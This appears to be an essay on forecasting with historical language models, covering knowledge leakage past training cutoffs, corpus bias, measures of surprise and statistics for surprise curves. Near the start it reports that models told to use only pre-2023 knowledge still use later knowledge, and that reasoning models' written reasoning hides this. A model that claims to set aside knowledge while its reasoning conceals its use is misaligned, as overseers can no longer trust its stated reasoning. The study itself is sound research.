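Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine more recent models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using about 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023, then compared their Brier scores on questions settled before all the models' cutoffs with their scores on questions settled after them. If the instruction had worked, the scores should have been similar. It closed 48% of the gap overall, but the result varied by topic, from 91% for business questions to 33% for politics and geopolitics, which are closest to the events on historical timelines.

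Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 compared with 0.064). Their written reasoning almost never mentioned anything from after the date in the instruction, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

The later questions could have been harder. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two models had similar scores on questions settled after both cutoffs. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. But DeepSeek's later training data also contained more legitimate background on those months, so its advantage may not come entirely from knowing the answers.

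Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate these causes. If a model's average Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without leaked knowledge could have been anything from 0.15 to 1. Narrowing this range requires outside information, such as the scores of a similar model whose training data could not have included the answers.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a forecast's score a lot. In Zhang and Stadie's model of leakage, leaked text moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth, which lowers the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w). In the example of war by 1940, moving halfway would raise the forecast from 20% to 60%. The Brier score would fall from 0.64 to 0.16, which is 75% of the improvement that perfect memory would bring.

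Training data can hint at the answer to a question without stating it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that models learn from accounts written after an event as well as from reports at the time. Most of a modern model's training text about 1930 comes from books and articles whose writers knew what happened in 1939.

### Whose expectations

Even a well-made forecast from a vintage model represents only the people whose writing is in the corpus. For TypewriterLM, 97.7% of the corpus comes from digitized books in the Harvard Library, with a bias towards American publications, and another 1.7% comes from the British Library. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus lacks historical records from other English-speaking regions and sources in other languages, and they call the result one possible worldview of 1913. The model's expectations about the Balkans or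 China would therefore come mainly from British and American accounts.

Ordinary people's speech makes up a tiny part of the corpus. The records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, include testimony from witnesses and defendants who would never have published a book. These records total 39 million tokens, and the Harvard books have about 1,350 times as many.

Talkie was trained on a broader mix of texts that includes newspapers, but its answers suggest a similar bias. The historian at Res Obscura asked it 70 times for its profession, age and place of residence. The imagined speakers were overwhelmingly male, and a surprising number lived in London. Their professions included physician, journalist and gentleman.

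Training also gives each word about the same weight, however many people read the text. A 300,000-word treatise with 500 readers counts for three times as much as a 100,000-word novel with half a million readers. The model's probabilities are therefore closer to an average over surviving pages than over people, or even over readers.

Later events may affect which texts survive. Sarkar and Vafa point out that a corpus can contain hindsight even if every text in it predates the cutoff, as when it covers only companies that stayed in business. Libraries could introduce a similar bias if they bought or preserved old books because their authors or subjects had become important. A 1913 pamphlet that correctly warned of war might have been more likely to survive than one that warned of a war that never came.

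Yakura and colleagues caution that a conversation with a historical model does not establish what people of the time believed. The same applies to its forecasts. One could measure the archive's influence by training two models with the same cutoff, one on newspapers and one on library books, and comparing their forecasts on the same questions. If one gave a European war a probability of 15% and the other 40%, calling either figure what people expected in 1913 would be misleading.

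## What a rise or spike in surprise establishes

In everyday language, "surprise" means more than improbability. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman note that their abstract has exactly 190 words, a number that readers had no reason to expect but that surprises nobody. They argue that a fact is surprising to a person only if it is both unexpected and significant to that person. Other philosophers disagree about what surprise requires besides improbability, and *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* argues that even such a run does not qualify. Surprisal can't settle this dispute, because every sequence of 92 fair coin tosses has a surprisal of 92 bits, whether it is all heads or an irregular mixture.

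### Weaver's surprise index

In 1948, the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a measure that compares the probability of what happened with the probability one would expect on average. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives the formula for outcome i:

Sᵢ = (p₁² + p₂² + ... + pₙ²) / pᵢ

The numerator is the average probability of the outcomes, weighted by how often each one occurs. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.1 and the other two possible outcomes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. The numerator is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.54, and dividing it by 0.1 gives an index of 5.4. If there are ten outcomes with a probability of 0.1 each, the numerator is 0.1 and the index is 1. The surprisal is 3.3 bits in both cases.

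The index depends on which outcomes one distinguishes. Any particular bridge hand has a probability of one in 635,013,559,600, or 39.2 bits of surprisal. If every hand is a separate outcome, they all have an index of 1, including thirteen spades. But as *Unlikely Events and Coincidence* points out, only one of these hands is newsworthy. If we combine all the others into a single outcome, "an ordinary hand", the index of thirteen spades rises to about 635 billion.

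A language model's surprisal could even be lower for the remarkable hand than for an ordinary one. According to Science News Letter's *Thirteen Spades* (1935), newspapers reported such a hand two or three times a year. Talkie's corpus probably contains similar reports, while most ordinary hands never appeared in print.

Researchers could calculate Weaver's index for every token in an event description, because the software already has the probabilities of all the alternatives. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 surnames, whichever name appears adds 10 bits to the score but has an index of 1. If the model instead gives one word a probability of 99%, and a different word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 appears, that word also adds 10 bits, but its index is about 1,000. If most of talkie's rise came from tokens with an index near 1, the main cause would be more open choices,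 such as names, in the later descriptions, rather than more words that contradict a confident prediction.

Calculating the index for a whole description would be much harder, because the sum would cover every string the model could have produced. Cook reports that Weaver failed to work out the sum even for the Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts. R. M. Redheffer solved that case in 1951.

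### Bayesian surprise

Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, defines surprise as the size of the change in an observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis M and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate its posterior probability, given some data D:

P(M | D) = P(D | M) × P(M) / P(D)

Bayesian surprise is the relative entropy between the prior and posterior probabilities:

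Bayesian surprise = sum over all M of P(M) × log₂ [P(M) / P(M | D)]

If the data leaves every probability unchanged, the result is zero.

Baldi's main example is the "snow" on a television without a signal. An exact pattern of random dots has very high surprisal. When the snow first appears, it also has high Bayesian surprise, because the viewer was expecting a programme. A few seconds later, the viewer expects snow. Each new frame still has as much surprisal as before, but it no longer changes the viewer's beliefs.

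For a simpler comparison, suppose someone tosses a coin and initially considers every possible bias equally probable. Heads on the first toss has a surprisal of 1 bit and, by Baldi's formula, a Bayesian surprise of 0.44 bits. If the first 98 tosses are half heads and half tails, heads on the next toss still has a surprisal of 1 bit, but its Bayesian surprise is only 0.007 bits because one more toss hardly changes what the person believes about the coin. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, likewise reserve the word "surprise" for observations that substantially affect beliefs, however rare the observations are.

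A reader might think there is a 20% chance of a European war within ten years, and give a report that Germany is leaving the League of Nations a probability of 4% if war is coming and 1% if it isn't. The report then has a surprisal of 6 bits and raises the reader's probability of war to 50%, which is a Bayesian surprise of 0.28 bits. A string of 20 random letters has a surprisal of 94 bits if all letters are equally probable. The string is just as improbable whether or not war is coming, so its Bayesian surprise on this question is zero.

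A spike in surprise does not show that an event was important, because surprisal measures only how improbable the text is under the model. A description of the discovery of penicillin could have low surprisal if it says in familiar words that a mould kills bacteria, while a description of a minor treaty could have high surprisal because it includes the unfamiliar name of the town where diplomats signed it.

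One could approximate Bayesian surprise by adding an event description to a vintage model's prompt and measuring how much its normalized forecasts on other questions change. If a description raised talkie's forecast of war by 1940 from 20% to 45%, its Bayesian surprise on that question would be about 0.20 bits. Any added text can shift a model's probabilities, so one would need to compare this change with the change caused by irrelevant descriptions of similar length.

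### Possible reasons for talkie's rise and plateau

Talkie's surprise curve rises most in the 1950s and 1960s and then levels off. Levine and colleagues present it as an attempt to understand how the model anticipates the future, but they don't explain why those two decades stand out. In discussing similar curves, Luo and colleagues consider a rise after the cutoff natural in models not trained on later events, and Liu attributes the gradual rise in Lüshi-1840's surprise to missing sources. Neither of these general explanations gives a reason to expect a particularly strong rise 20 to 40 years after the cutoff. The more specific explanations below are hypotheses, and several of them could be true at once.

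New vocabulary is an obvious possible cause of the rise, since descriptions of the 1950s and 1960s often need words such as "Sputnik" and "NATO". If new words caused the rise, most of the additional surprisal would come from a few tokens in each description. The rise would also shrink if researchers left out every description containing a word that was rare before 1931. The plateau is harder to explain this way, because later decades brought new words too, such as "AIDS" and "internet". Researchers could check whether the share of new words stops growing around 1970 by counting them in each decade's descriptions, without running a model.

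Unfamiliar names could explain both the timing of the rise and the plateau. Many of the people who dominated the news in the 1930s and 1940s were already prominent in 1930, including Churchill, Stalin and Mussolini. By 1970, most of that generation had died or left public life, so almost every name in the news would have been new to talkie. If so, a model with a 1913 cutoff should have its steepest rise earlier, perhaps in the 1930s and 1940s. Talkie's surprise should also be relatively low for later events involving people who were prominent by 1930, such as Churchill's return as prime minister in 1951. To measure the effect of names, researchers could replace them with roles such as "the British prime minister" and see how much of the rise remains.

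The mix of subjects in the *New York Times* list may also change over time. Suppose descriptions of wars, elections and disasters average 1.5 bits per byte in every decade, and those of science, sport and culture average 1.8. If the second group grew from 20% to 50% of the list, the overall average would rise from 1.56 to 1.65. Researchers could label the descriptions by subject and recalculate the curve with the same mix in every decade. They could also plot talkie's scores on HISTORY-EVENT by decade, leaving out the year sentence, to see whether events chosen by Wikipedia's editors produce a curve of the same shape.

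Shorter descriptions could raise the curve because a model has little context for the opening words, which make up a larger share of a short description. Suppose the opening adds 30 bits of surprisal to every description, on top of 1 bit per byte. A 100-byte description would then score 1.30 bits per byte and an 80-byte one 1.375. If length is the cause, talkie's modern twin should show a similar rise, and the rise should disappear when researchers compare descriptions of equal length.

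The average surprisal of a group of texts also depends on how it is calculated. Liu divides the group's total surprisal by its total length, which gives long texts more weight. Averaging the separate scores gives every text equal weight. For example, a 40-byte description with 80 bits of surprisal scores 2.0 bits per byte, and a 120-byte description with 144 bits scores 1.2. Averaging the two scores gives 1.6, but dividing total surprisal by total length gives 1.4. A change in the mix of short and long descriptions can therefore affect one average more than the other.

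Leaked text may have lowered talkie's surprise in the 1930s and 1940s, making the rise appear later than it would have without leaks. Suppose each leak lowered a description's score by 0.467 bits per byte, which is talkie's average rise on the Wikipedia events. Leaks would then have to affect about 21% of a decade's descriptions to lower the decade's average by 0.1 bits per byte. This is conceivable for the 1940s, because the Second World War probably accounts for a large share of that decade's events, but less likely for the 1930s. If leaks did delay the rise, surprise should be low for New Deal laws and the war but not for unrelated events of the same years, and the curve should rise sooner after 1930 when American politics and the war are left out.

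The events of the 1950s and 1960s may also have been harder to foresee. If so, talkie's forecasts should be worse for those decades than for the 1930s, even when the possible outcomes have similar wording. As another test, researchers could invent plausible alternatives to the real events of each decade, using the same kinds of names and vocabulary. If talkie's surprise rises as much for the invented events as for the real ones, the rise comes from the subjects and wording rather than from what happened.

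A ceiling could explain the plateau, though not the rise before it. The limit more likely lies in the descriptions than in the measure. Once almost all the descriptions contain unfamiliar names, later decades can't add many more, and common words such as "the" and "of" remain easy to predict. The share of tokens with high surprisal should then stop growing around 1970, and the plateau should begin later in a model with a later cutoff. The measure itself does not seem to have reached a limit at talkie's average of about 1.6 bits per byte for later events, since Kocur's largest Polish model averaged about 4 on terms from after its cutoff. This comparison is rough because the languages and texts differ.

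Scoring the modern twin on the same descriptions would be the most useful first test of whether their length and subject contribute to the rise, but it would not remove the effect of new words and names. The Ranke models could help test that effect because they have different cutoffs. If the steepest rise stayed in the 1950s and 1960s for every cutoff, the events or descriptions of those decades would probably be the cause. If it moved with the cutoff, unfamiliar names would become a more likely explanation.

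A statistical model could estimate the effects of length, subject, names and new words together, but some of these effects are hard to separate from how unexpected the event was. "Sputnik" was a new word because artificial satellites were new. Removing the word's effect could therefore remove part of what made the event hard to foresee.

### How certain a peak is

The uncertainty of a decade's average depends on how many descriptions it includes and how much their scores vary. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per byte. If the scores are independent, the 95% interval is

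average ± 1.96 × 0.5 / √(number of descriptions)

The interval is ±0.06 for 300 descriptions and ±0.18 for 30, which is roughly the number per decade in the early part of HISTORY-EVENT. A small peak in the smaller group could easily be due to chance.

Events in the same decade aren't independent, however. Dozens of descriptions may concern the same war and repeat the same names. If descriptions come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between scores in the same group, then

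effective number = number of descriptions / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If 300 descriptions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they are equivalent to about 81 independent descriptions, and the interval widens from ±0.06 to ±0.11. Levine and colleagues do not say whether their intervals account for this correlation.

Resampling by blocks of time handles the problem without requiring an assumed correlation. The researcher draws whole years or decades at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many blocks as the original data. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Liu resampled decades to get the interval of 1.33 to 1.44 for Lüshi-1840's ratio of ratios. Resampling single years gave an interval about half as wide, from 1.36 to 1.41.

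This method works less well for the average of a single decade, which has only ten years to resample. Adding many more events would not fully solve the problem, because they would still come from the same ten years. The claim about talkie's steepest rise depends on just two decades. Llama's ratio of 1.42 has a similar weakness, because its 38 later events come from about two years and many of them may concern the same few wars and elections.

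Searching for the most unusual decade also makes false discoveries more likely. If each of the eight decades from 1931 to 2010 has a 5% chance of appearing unusual by accident, and the decades are independent, the chance that at least one does is 34%. With 80 single years, it is 98%. Trying different bin widths or looking for pairs of decades raises the risk further.

To account for having searched for the highest decade, a researcher could shuffle the years after the cutoff many times and record the highest decade average in each shuffled curve. If the real peak is higher than 95% of these, chance is an unlikely explanation. The researcher should shuffle short blocks of years rather than single years, because neighbouring years are related. The same test works for the steepest rise, using the largest increase between decades instead of the highest average. Another simple check is to move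 the decade boundaries by five years.

A single event's score can be well above its decade's average by chance. Suppose a decade has 300 independent scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per byte. The 95% interval for their average is ±0.06, but about 95% of the individual scores fall within ±1.0 of the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest will typically be about 1.4 above the average, so a description that scores 0.3 above it is unremarkable. To find out whether an event itself stands out, researchers should compare several paraphrases of it with descriptions of similar events, matched for length and for how familiar the names are.

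### Claims and the evidence they need

The table lists claims one might base on a surprise score or curve, from most modest to most ambitious. Luo and colleagues' comparison with Llama supports the modest claims, and Liu's experiment with added court records supports the claim about missing training data. The talkie results support the claim that surprise rises after 1930, but not a claim about what the model expected.

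| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This model differs from the reference model on these texts. | Both models' scores on the same texts, with intervals that allow for related events |
| The difference grows after the cutoff. | A ratio of ratios that uses the same dates for both models, checked with other reference models |
| The rise comes from what is missing in the training data. | Models that differ only in the text in question, with a change in surprise at the dates that text covers |
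| Surprise rises most in a particular decade. | The same result on a second list of events, with a correction for searching many dates (a change of test text produced a false step at 1644 for the model trained on Liu's badly dated first corpus) |
| The events, and not just their descriptions, cause the rise. | A rise that remains with matched length, subjects and names, without scored years, and is larger for real events than for invented ones |
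| The model does not know of this event. | High surprise across several wordings, a corpus search that finds no account of the event, and failed recall by a model that can recall similar earlier events |
| The model did not expect this event. | No sign of leaked knowledge, and a low normalized forecast from a dated prompt, across several wordings and compared with realistic alternatives |
| The writing of the time gave little reason to expect this event. | Low forecasts from several capable models with different corpora, which have forecast other events well, and a reading of the relevant sources |
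| People of the time did not expect this event. | Direct evidence from different groups, such as letters, diaries, official assessments and market prices, in addition to the models' forecasts |
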